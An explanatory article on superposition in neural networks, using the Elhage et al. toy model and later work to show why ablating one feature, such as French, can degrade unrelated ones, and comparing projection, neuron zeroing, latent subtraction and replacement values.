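# Superposition interference: why removing one feature from a neural network can damage unrelated ones

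## Features, superposition and the toy model that shows it

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network but doesn't show what each part does, so researchers often find out by removing a part and recording what stops working.

Suppose a researcher removes the part of a language model that responds to French text. The model gets worse at French, as expected, but also at baseball statistics. This can happen even if French and baseball share no concept inside the model. Neural networks seem to store many more properties of their inputs than they have dimensions, so unrelated properties have to partly overlap. Removing one property therefore also removes part of the others it overlaps with.

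This crowded storage is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the standard account of it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They noted that under superposition, a researcher cannot simply remove a direction, even after establishing that it carries a feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a theoretical paper on how features are arranged relative to one another, argues that changing one feature inevitably disturbs others. It also distinguishes incidental sharing of dimensions from sharing that reflects structure in the data. The joint loss of French and baseball could come from either kind of sharing. Explaining why requires some vocabulary and one very small model.

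### Neurons, directions and features

A *neuron* in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. In the models below, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in its *activation space*, which has one dimension for each neuron. For example, two neurons with activations 0.8 and 0.1 give the point (0.8, 0.1) in a plane, while a layer of 4,000 neurons has a 4,000-dimensional activation space.

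A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a photograph showing a floppy ear. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively favoured the last.

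Their assumption that a feature is a direction in activation space matters more here. If the feature for French has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a sentence that scores 2 on that feature adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the activations, and every other active feature adds its own vector. A later layer can read the feature back with a dot product, multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. Some of the evidence for directions comes from older work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

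The *overlap* between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions; at 72 degrees it is about 0.31. Overlap matters because each feature is read out by taking a dot product with its direction. If the French and baseball directions each have length 1 and overlap by 0.31, then when French is active at strength 1 and baseball is absent, the readout for baseball is 0.31 instead of 0, a false reading called *interference*.

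A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. *Superposition* means that a network represents more than m features in that space, so some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the dimension. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the research since 2022, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count overlapping directions as superposition only if a single decoder can still recover the value of every feature to a stated accuracy.

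A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features, such as French text and baseball. Such neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis, but they do not prove it, and Shi and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample. If each of two neurons represents one feature and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, however, so their overlap is 0, and rotating back recovers both features fully. Whether features overlap depends on the angles between their directions, which a list of what each neuron responds to does not give.

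Researchers can remove something from a network in more than one way. *Ablation* takes something out of the activations while the network runs. For example, a researcher might set one neuron to zero or subtract the part of the activations that lies along the French direction. *Unlearning* changes the weights, the lasting numbers set by training, so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. A developer might want a model to forget how to culture a dangerous virus but still pass a cell biology exam. *Joint degradation* means that two abilities get worse when the researcher targeted only one.

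### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether they overlap. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by inventing the features. They trained a tiny network to compress these features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparsity imitates the world, where most sentences have nothing to do with baseball. The network multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, m being smaller than n:

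h = Wx

The result, h, is a point in an activation space of only m dimensions. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and h is the sum of these columns, each scaled by the value of its feature. To rebuild the input, the network applies the same matrix turned on its side (the transpose, Wᵀ), adds a constant for each feature (the bias, b), and passes the result through a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

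Training then adjusts W and b to reduce the reconstruction error, summed over all features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The factor Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i, which sets how heavily the loss penalizes errors on that feature. The discussion below assumes that every importance equals 1, so the factor drops out, and that features occur independently. Real features often occur together or exclude one another, which changes how the model arranges them.

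Everything about overlap sits in the product WᵀW, a square table with a row and a column for every feature. An entry on the diagonal is the squared length of one feature's direction, near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it has dropped it. An entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two directions, which equals their overlap when both have length 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the table the interference matrix. For five features spaced evenly around a circle, as the corners of a regular pentagon, its first row is

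1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

because two of the other directions lie 72 degrees away and two lie 144 degrees away. Each number gives the effect of one feature on the readout of feature 1. When feature 1 and one of its neighbours are both fully active, the readout for feature 1 is 1.31 and not 1, an example that *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses to introduce interference to mathematicians.

### Five features in a plane

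Elhage and colleagues begin with five features and two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the trained network represents two of them at right angles and drops the other three, whose columns in W shrink to zero. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two *antipodal pairs*, whose members point in opposite directions, and still drops the fifth. At 90 per cent sparsity, it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

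The features in that demonstration differ in importance, and this determines which drop out first. When all the features are equally important and each is active 5 per cent of the time, the best solution the researchers found is a regular pentagon. Training in two dimensions often stops at a worse arrangement, so they trained each model several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result by Saxe and colleagues, which for equal importances makes the loss behave like

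Σ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. They call the first sum *feature benefit*, since it falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, and it grows with the square of every overlap. Two features at right angles with three dropped score 3. A pentagon of full-length directions scores 0 on the first sum but 7.5 on the second, and no other placing of five full-length directions in a plane can do better than 7.5, by a general bound that Shi and colleagues set out: for d features in m dimensions the total squared overlap is at least d(d − m)/m. Shortening all five directions to a squared length of 0.4 brings the total down to 3, which is only a tie. A linear network gains nothing by crowding.

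### Why the ReLU and the bias change the answer

In the smallest case, Shi and colleagues put two features into a single dimension, each present (with value 1) with probability p, and give them opposite directions, so that h is the first feature minus the second. If only the first is present, h = 1 and the two readouts are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readouts are right. The same happens when only the second is present. When both are present, they cancel, h is 0, and the network misses both. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected loss is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected loss of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, its loss is a fiftieth of the alternative's.

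Dropping a feature adds to the loss every time that feature occurs, while storing two features as an antipodal pair adds to the loss only when both occur together, which is rare when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues make the same point more generally by sorting inputs by how many features are active. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature come to dominate the loss, and on inputs with exactly one, negative interference is, in their words, "free", meaning that it adds nothing to the loss.

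Positive interference causes error, which the bias can reduce. In the pentagon, a single feature at strength 1 produces a false 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and the ReLU lets these values through because they are positive. The squared error is 0.19 for each of the five features, or 0.95 in all. This is slightly better than using two antipodal pairs and dropping the fifth feature, which gives an error of 1 by the same count.

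With a bias of −0.1 and every direction lengthened slightly, to a squared length of 1.1, the active feature still reads 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. The false reading on each neighbour falls from 0.31 to 0.24, which cuts the squared error by about 40 per cent. Training produces this kind of solution: Elhage and colleagues report a slight negative bias in their pentagons, and directions a little longer than 1 to compensate. But the bias reduces small true readings as well as false ones. A feature present at strength 0.2 now reads 0.12, and one at 0.05 reads 0.

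If features only take the values 0 and 1, there are no faint true signals to lose, so the bias can remove more interference. With a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of about −0.45, a single active feature in the pentagon reads exactly 1 and all the others read exactly 0. Five such features give only 32 possible inputs, so the errors for each arrangement can be added up by hand. In the table below, any dropped feature gets a constant readout equal to its average value, which is the best guess available.

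| Chance that a feature is active | Two at right angles, three dropped | Two antipodal pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 0.030 |

*Expected squared error per input, for five equally important, independent features with values 0 or 1 in two dimensions.*

The pairs do better than the right-angled arrangement once the chance of activity drops below one third, and the pentagon does better than the pairs below about 0.13. These thresholds were calculated for three fixed arrangements, not measured in training, and they would change if feature values ranged between 0 and 1. Still, Elhage and colleagues saw the arrangements appear in the same order. No two features in the calculation share a meaning, so the overlaps come only from the shortage of dimensions.

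The remaining error in this pentagon comes entirely from features that occur together. Two active neighbours each read 1.45. Two active features that are not neighbours both read 0, and the absent feature between them reads 0.45. If all five are active, the arrows sum to zero and every output is 0, as it is for an empty input. The directions and the bias are fitted together to inputs with few active features, and an ablation that alters one direction changes the readouts of the others by calculable amounts.

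### More features, and actual neurons

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the toy network produces more shapes of the same sort. To sort them, Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of a feature, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i. A feature at right angles to all others has dimensionality 1. A member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and a corner of a pentagon has 2/5, since the squared entries in its row of the table above add up to 2.5. The dimensionalities of trained features cluster at the values for particular shapes: antipodal pairs, triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons and a twisted cube called the square antiprism (3/8).

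These shapes are at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own small group. Removing one feature from a network built this way could damage at most a few others.

The hidden layer in all these models has no neurons in the strict sense, because its axes are arbitrary. Rotating every direction by the same angle doesn't change WᵀW, so it doesn't change the output. To get real neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each feature, using 40 neurons and 100 features, this time of graded importance. When the features were dense, every neuron served a single feature. When each feature was active a tenth of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. When each was active one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Crowding can therefore make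 neurons polysemantic, although the rotated pair of features shows that neurons can also be polysemantic without it.

### What later work kept and what it changed

Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of an ambiguous word may be a sum of vectors for its separate senses. The 2022 paper added a demonstration of superposition in networks whose features are known exactly, and a theory of when it occurs. Researchers at Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core results, in comments that appear with the paper.

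In one of those comments, Redwood found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, representing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension change considerably with a different activation function. In another, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found a regime that the original paper had missed. When the features are not very sparse and both are important, they can point in the *same* direction, each with a weight near 0.71, even though they are unrelated in the data. Complete positive overlap therefore does not prove that two features share a concept.

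Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model, and thought superposition itself was much more likely than its geometry to carry over to real networks. The survey by Shi and colleagues also treats the catalogue of shapes as tentative, and notes that a closely related toy model with a different loss tends to form one large crowded block where the ReLU model forms small ones. It adds that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when the network has more than enough neurons, and that some of what language models represent varies along curves or spans several dimensions, so it can't all be described as one direction per feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference is not merely noise to filter out, since it can help the reconstruction when features are correlated.

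A network's size also affects superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that weak superposition, the regime assumed by earlier theories of how performance improves with size, may be less relevant to large language models. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in a typical input. Although the features were statistically identical, narrow networks represented some and dropped the rest. These networks still always represented more features than they had dimensions. As the researchers widened the network, the share of features it represented rose smoothly to 100 per cent. Beyond that width, the loss fell in inverse proportion to width and grew roughly with the square of the number of active features, as one would expect if features that occur together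 cause most of the error.

At that scale, Guo and colleagues can predict the loss without assuming that features form pentagons. They treat the directions as close to random, with an average squared overlap of about one divided by the width. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is then about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon, but each feature overlaps by roughly that much with thousands of others instead of the four in the pentagon.

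## How removing one feature damages another

Removing a feature that has overlaps of about 0.03 with thousands of others could cause a lot of damage or hardly any, depending on how a researcher removes it and what the rest of the network does afterwards. The geometry gives a first estimate of the damage for three common removal methods. Unless a source is named, the formulas and percentages below are hand calculations from that geometry, not measurements. They assume every direction has length 1 unless another length is given.

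### Projecting out a direction

Let wᵢ be the direction for French, wⱼ the direction for baseball and c their overlap. The activations h have a part of size wᵢ·h along the French direction. *Projecting out* that direction means subtracting this part:

h′ = h − (wᵢ·h) wᵢ

Suppose an English sentence activates only baseball, at strength 1, so that h = wⱼ. Its readout for French is c, which is pure interference. The projection subtracts c wᵢ all the same, and the readout for baseball falls to

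wⱼ·h′ = 1 − c² = 1 − cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The overlap enters twice because a fraction c of the baseball vector lies along the French direction, and a fraction c of what the projection removes lies along the baseball direction.

When one feature is removed from the pentagon, each neighbour at 72 degrees therefore loses about 9.5 per cent of its signal, and each feature at 144 degrees loses about 65 per cent. In an antipodal pair, the partner loses all of its signal. The ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless in the intact toy network, but here they do as much damage as positive ones of the same size, because the loss depends on the square of the overlap. A projection removes a whole line through the origin, including the half that points away from the removed feature.

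For the pentagon, these percentages understate the damage. The projection flattens the plane, so the four remaining features all lie on one line. If the features are numbered around the circle and feature 1 is removed, feature 3 is 144 degrees from the removed direction. When only feature 3 is active, its readout is now 0.35, but the readout for feature 2 is 0.56. In the version fitted to features that are either 0 or 1, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the readout for feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.05 and feature 2 gets a false reading of 0.36, so the output indicates the wrong feature.

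If French is also active, with both features at strength 1 and 72 degrees apart, the baseball readout is 1.31 before the projection and 0.90 after it. Most of that drop comes from removing French's false contribution, which brings the readout closer to its true value of 1. But a later layer may still perform worse if training fitted its weights to the higher readout.

### Zeroing a neuron

Setting neuron k to zero is the same operation with the neuron's coordinate axis in place of wᵢ. Feature j's overlap with that axis is its weight on the neuron, wⱼₖ, so the feature loses wⱼₖ² of its signal. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.6 loses 36 per cent.

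The counterexample from Shi and colleagues is the perpendicular pair rotated by 45 degrees, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Projecting out either feature leaves the other untouched. But each feature has a weight of magnitude 0.71 on each neuron, so zeroing one neuron halves both. A researcher who saw French and baseball both fall by half might wrongly suspect a shared concept or superposition.

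The ablation also creates an overlap between the two directions. With the first neuron at zero, they shrink to (0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71), which are opposite. An input that contains both features had the activations (1.41, 0) and now has (0, 0), so the network loses both features completely.

### Subtracting a dictionary latent

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, has a direction and an activation, and the activation is zero on most inputs. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, ablate a latent by subtracting its activation a times its direction:

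h′ = h − t a wᵢ

Here t is the fraction to remove, and t = 1 removes all of it. Suppose French truly has strength xᵢ and baseball xⱼ, with no other feature active and the latent's direction equal to the true French direction. After complete removal, the readout for baseball is

xⱼ + c (xᵢ − a)

If the latent's activation a equals the true strength of French, the subtraction removes exactly French's contribution, and the baseball readout is correct. The subtraction distorts that readout only when a is wrong. In projection, a is the raw dot product wᵢ·h, which always includes an error of c xⱼ from baseball.

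A latent can avoid that error on most inputs. In the simplest design, its activation is ReLU(wᵢ·h + b), which equals ReLU(c + b) when only baseball is active, at strength 1. The latent therefore stays inactive if the bias b is at or below −c, which requires a negative bias only when the overlap c is positive.

| Feature active alone | Overlap with the removed feature | Loss from projection | Loss from subtracting the latent, no bias | The same, bias of −0.31 |
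|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 72 degrees away | 0.31 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Pentagon, 144 degrees away | −0.81 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Antipodal partner | −1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

*Share of its own signal that each feature loses, for directions of length 1.*

In this design, the bias also lowers the latent's activation when French is present. With a bias of −0.31, the latent fires at 0.69 on a French sentence of strength 1, so the subtraction leaves 31 per cent of the feature behind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used JumpReLU SAEs, which avoid this. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero below a learned threshold and passes the value on unchanged above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent would output zero for the false 0.31, and the subtraction would still remove all of French.

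No threshold helps when the two features occur together. If the latent fires at the full dot product, 1 + c, the subtraction removes c² from baseball, just as projection does. If the two features are 144 degrees apart, the dot product is only 0.19, so a latent with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't fire, and nothing is removed, not even French.

### The total, and how thinly it spreads

If a network represents n features as evenly spread unit-length directions in d dimensions, projecting out any one direction removes n/d features' worth of signal, summed over all features. Evenly spread means that the squared overlaps of the n directions with an axis have the same sum for every axis. By Pythagoras, the squared overlaps of one direction with any d axes at right angles to one another add up to 1. For n directions they add up to n, so the average per axis is n/d. When the directions are evenly spread,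 every axis has this average, including the one projected out.

Of the total loss, n/d, the target feature's own signal accounts for 1, and damage to the other features accounts for the remaining n/d − 1. In the pentagon, the total is 5/2 = 2.5, so the other four features lose 1.5 between them. Two lose about 0.095 each, and two lose about 0.65 each.

The total damage does not determine how the damage is divided among features. When four features in two dimensions form two antipodal pairs, removing one feature does a total damage of 2. The target loses 1, and its antipodal partner loses the other 1. For the rotated pair of features on two neurons, the total is 2/2 = 1. Projecting out one feature's direction takes all of that from the target, while zeroing a neuron takes half from each feature.

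Real networks have far more dimensions. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model still used in research, has a width of 768. If it stored 32,768 features in evenly spread directions, the squared overlaps with any one direction would total 42.7, including that direction's overlap with itself. Projecting out one direction would therefore remove almost 42 features' worth of signal beyond the target. That loss would be spread across 32,767 other features, so each would lose only about 0.13 per cent on average. As the number of features grows, the average loss approaches 1/d, where d is the layer's width, so storing more features barely changes it.

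The losses vary around that average. If the directions are random, the typical overlap is about 0.036. The largest overlap between a removed feature and any of the 32,767 others should be about 0.15, which means a loss of about 2 per cent. Among all 537 million pairs in the dictionary, the largest should be about 0.21, a loss of between 4 and 5 per cent. Removing the French feature would take 10 per cent of the baseball feature's signal only if their directions had an overlap of 0.32, which is nearly nine times the typical value and would almost never occur by random placement.

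So crowding alone should slightly weaken nearly every feature without markedly weakening any one unrelated feature. If removing one direction makes the baseball feature collapse, there must be another cause.

### How one unrelated feature could still lose a lot

Removing one feature would damage another if the two had an unusually large overlap. Random placement does not produce such overlaps, so later parts of the explanation have to cover where they come from.

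Removing many directions at once would also damage unrelated features. Projecting out 100 random directions removes about 100 of the 768 dimensions, and the average unrelated feature loses 100/768, or 13 per cent. A researcher who wants to erase a broad subject may well remove that many. Subtracting latents does much less damage in this case, because ablating an inactive latent has no effect. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used, about 100 of some 16,000 latents are active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). If a researcher ablates 100 random latents, fewer than one of them on average will be active on a given token.

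Many experiments remove something much larger than a direction. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, alternates between attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons. Li and Subramani studied five models of up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each task, they looked for the *circuit*, the set of parts that matter most for it. They then set a circuit to zero and measured accuracy on every task.

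When circuits consisted of whole heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy hardly more than removing another task's circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with the other. When circuits consisted of single neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. One proposed explanation is superposition, since the circuits of two tasks that use different features in the same block will inevitably share that block. Another is that the shared blocks do general work that every task needs. In the one model examined closely, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Either explanation would account for the joint damage, and the accuracy figures don't support one over the other.

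A small loss of signal can also cause a large loss of output when a readout is close to its threshold. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which the baseball signal exceeds 0.99. When the signal is at its full strength of 1, the output is 0.01. Reducing the signal by 0.13 per cent cuts the output by 13 per cent, and reducing it by 1 per cent cuts the output to zero. The trained pentagon shows a mild form of this effect, as its bias of −0.45 turns a 65 per cent loss of signal into a 95 per cent loss of output.

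Miao and colleagues found evidence of such thresholds in a network that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional shapes. They ran 848,000 ablations, one for each of 16 latents in 53,000 shapes, and removed each latent's activation in steps of 5 per cent. As they removed more, the error rose slowly, then jumped, then levelled off. The jump was sharper for latents with more effect on the output, and for those latents it tended to come when about half of the activation was gone.

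If unrelated features follow the same curve, losing 2 per cent of their activation should usually do less than 2 per cent of the possible damage, because most features are well away from the jump. Features that activate weakly on a particular input would be the exceptions. But the experiment reduced each latent's own activation and did not track its neighbours, and a network for shapes may behave differently from one for text.

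### Later layers that compensate

The formulas cover only the layer where the feature is removed. How later layers react to the changed activations is hard to calculate. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Many Are My Names*, when they added latents' directions to a language model's activations and measured the movement along another direction in later layers. Some of that movement results from overlap alone. They judged that no formula could give the size of this part, because later layers transform the activations they receive, so they estimated it separately for each layer using 40 random latents.

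The rest of the network often reacts to a removal in a way that reduces the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later parts of the model. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

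Rushing and Nanda found that when an attention head is ablated, later parts of the model often compensate for the loss. This *self-repair* appeared in several families of models, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head than with it. Later parts can also do worse after an ablation and add to the damage. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and did not study it.

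Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Transformers contain a step called LayerNorm, which divides the activations by a number proportional to their length. If an ablation shortens the activations, this step enlarges whatever is left. One rough estimate is that this makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

When only baseball is active, projecting out French leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²). Scaling that vector back to length 1 raises baseball's readout from 1 − c² to √(1 − c²). In the pentagon, a neighbour of the removed feature then keeps 95 per cent of its readout instead of 90, and a feature at 144 degrees keeps 59 per cent instead of 35. When the overlap is small, rescaling restores about half of the loss.

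Another part of the repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed one. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x without any new component compensating. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Its test case is a much-studied task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. In that task, all seven heads that fitted the paper's predictions were opposing components of this kind.

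Other experiments suggest that some parts do become more active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one after another, ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression was left.

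*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) identifies backups by looking for heads whose importance grows after the main heads are removed. It checks each suspected backup by holding it at its old activation during the ablation and measuring how much worse the model does. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 test cases.

Repair by later layers complicates any comparison between a target and a bystander. If later layers restore French but not baseball, the bystander can appear more damaged than the removed feature. If they restore baseball, the researcher misses a real overlap. However, the experiments on repair removed heads and layers rather than individual features, and most of them measured the effect on a single predicted word. They don't show how much of a 2 per cent loss in one unrelated feature a network would repair.

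### Copies that survive

A network may also hold the same information in more than one place, so an ablation may remove less than the researcher intended. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they already knew it was tied to. They give two reasons. An SAE often splits one feature across several latents (they use a rough figure of two or three), and the others remain when one is ablated. The model also keeps the same information at several positions in the text, so it can recover at one position what it lost at another.

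Projecting out a latent's direction is more likely than subtracting the latent to remove a split feature, but it is also more likely to harm unrelated features on inputs where the target is absent. This is because projection acts on every input, while subtraction acts only where the latent fires. Suppose a feature is split between two latents that fire on different inputs and whose directions overlap by 0.9. Subtracting the first latent changes nothing on inputs where only the second fires. Projecting out the first direction removes 81 per cent of the second's squared length on those inputs.

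Copies can hide collateral damage in the same way. The baseball feature might lose a tenth of its signal in one layer while a second copy, written by a later layer, keeps the output steady. A test that finds no joint damage therefore doesn't show that two directions are at right angles.

### What to put in place of the removed value

Projection sets the activations' component along the French direction to zero, and zeroing a neuron does the same to that neuron's activation. Zero is a natural choice only if it is a normal value for that component or neuron. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation may produce a combination of activations that no input could produce and that the network was never trained to handle.

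Suppose the part along the French direction is usually close to 2, on all kinds of text. If a researcher replaces it with a constant v, the baseball readout changes by

−c (wᵢ·h − v)

With an overlap of 0.31 and v = 0, this is a shift of about −0.62 on a typical input, whether or not the text is about baseball. *Mean ablation* sets v to the average value, here 2, so the shift averages out to zero. But it does not undo the collateral loss, since the gap between the readout with baseball and the readout without it still shrinks from 1 to 1 − c², whatever the value of v.

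Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or push it into a state that did not occur in training. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that damages the model's predictions least. They prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

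They compared the methods on the task with the two names in GPT-2 small. For the median head or block, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as *resample ablation*, which inserts the component's value from another input. So nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it carried. These figures cover only whole heads and blocks on one task, but they suggest that joint degradation after zero ablation may come more from an abnormal value than from either crowding or shared meaning.

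Zero ablation also has the strongest effect on the rescaling step. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zero ablation shortened the activations every time, mean ablation did so 98.75 per cent of the time, and resample ablation 90.66 per cent. Zeroing a last-layer head in the same model, where only rescaling could compensate, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

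*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. If a researcher averages over French texts alone, the replacement still carries the information that the text is French, so the ablation removes little of it.

Setting a unit to its mean activation can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that it did significantly more damage in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Sparsity may be the reason. If a unit is inactive on most images, its usual value is zero, and its mean is a small value it rarely takes.

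The choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters in some experiments. When Li and Subramani repeated their work on circuits with mean ablation, the accuracy losses across pairs of tasks correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation for circuits of heads and blocks. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit. Mean ablation also made the damage more specific. With one method, ablating a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 36.1 points more than ablating another task's neurons, compared with a gap of 29.4 points under zero ablation. With the other method, the gap was 30.7 points instead of 26.8. One would expect this if setting activations to zero itself caused part of the damage to unrelated tasks.

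## Sharing dimensions and sharing a concept

Ablating a French feature can make a model worse at baseball, even with a sensible replacement value. The French and baseball features may merely use some of the same dimensions, or the network may represent something that French and baseball have in common. People call both "sharing", so each needs its own definition.

Two features *share dimensions* if their directions overlap or if both have weight on the same neuron. The perpendicular pair rotated by 45 degrees meets only the second condition, because both features have weight on both neurons but their directions don't overlap. In a real layer, nearly every pair of features shares dimensions, because two directions are almost never at exactly 90 degrees. How much two features overlap therefore matters more than whether they overlap at all.

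Two features *share a concept* if there is a third feature that meets three conditions:

- It is part of both, so each of the two directions is a sum that includes the third feature's direction.
- It is active whenever either of the two is active.
- Later layers use it on behalf of both.

For "Paris" and "Lyon", the third feature could be "French city". It is active whenever a text mentions either city, and a later layer could use it to predict "France".

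The condition about later layers is included because a network can represent a property without depending on it much. Shi and colleagues cite an example from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which studied neurons that respond to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to draw a similar distinction between composition and superposition. With composition, one neuron represents red, another represents square, and a red square activates both. Removing the red neuron damages red squares and red circles because they share the concept of red. With the most extreme superposition, each coloured shape gets its own arbitrary pattern over four neurons, much as four bits can encode sixteen numbers. Removing a neuron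 then damages every item whose pattern uses it, whatever the item's colour or shape.

Olah argues that sharing dimensions and sharing a concept compete for a layer's capacity. A layer of m on/off neurons can store only m features that combine freely, or exponentially many items that never occur together. A network can still do some of both, for instance by letting colours overlap with other colours and shapes with other shapes.

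### From joint damage to a shared concept

A researcher who takes joint degradation as evidence of a shared concept is making this argument:

1. Removing something aimed at ability A makes both A and B worse.
2. So A and B have an internal part in common.
3. So that part stands for something that A and B have in common.

Two abilities that get worse together after an ablation don't necessarily share a part, because the ablation may have damaged the model in general. If a researcher zeroes a whole block, the model may get worse at French and baseball, but also at arithmetic and everything else. Li and Janson's results suggest that an abnormal replacement value can have this effect. Someone who tested only French and baseball would see what looks like a specific link.

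B's computation may also depend on A's output. Suppose a model works out which currency people use in Lyon by first identifying the country and then retrieving that country's currency. Removing the feature for "France" would ruin the answer even if the directions for "France" and "euro" were at right angles. The damage runs one way, since the model could still identify France after losing "euro". Overlap, by contrast, is symmetric, because projecting out either of two features removes the same fraction of the other, equal to the squared overlap.

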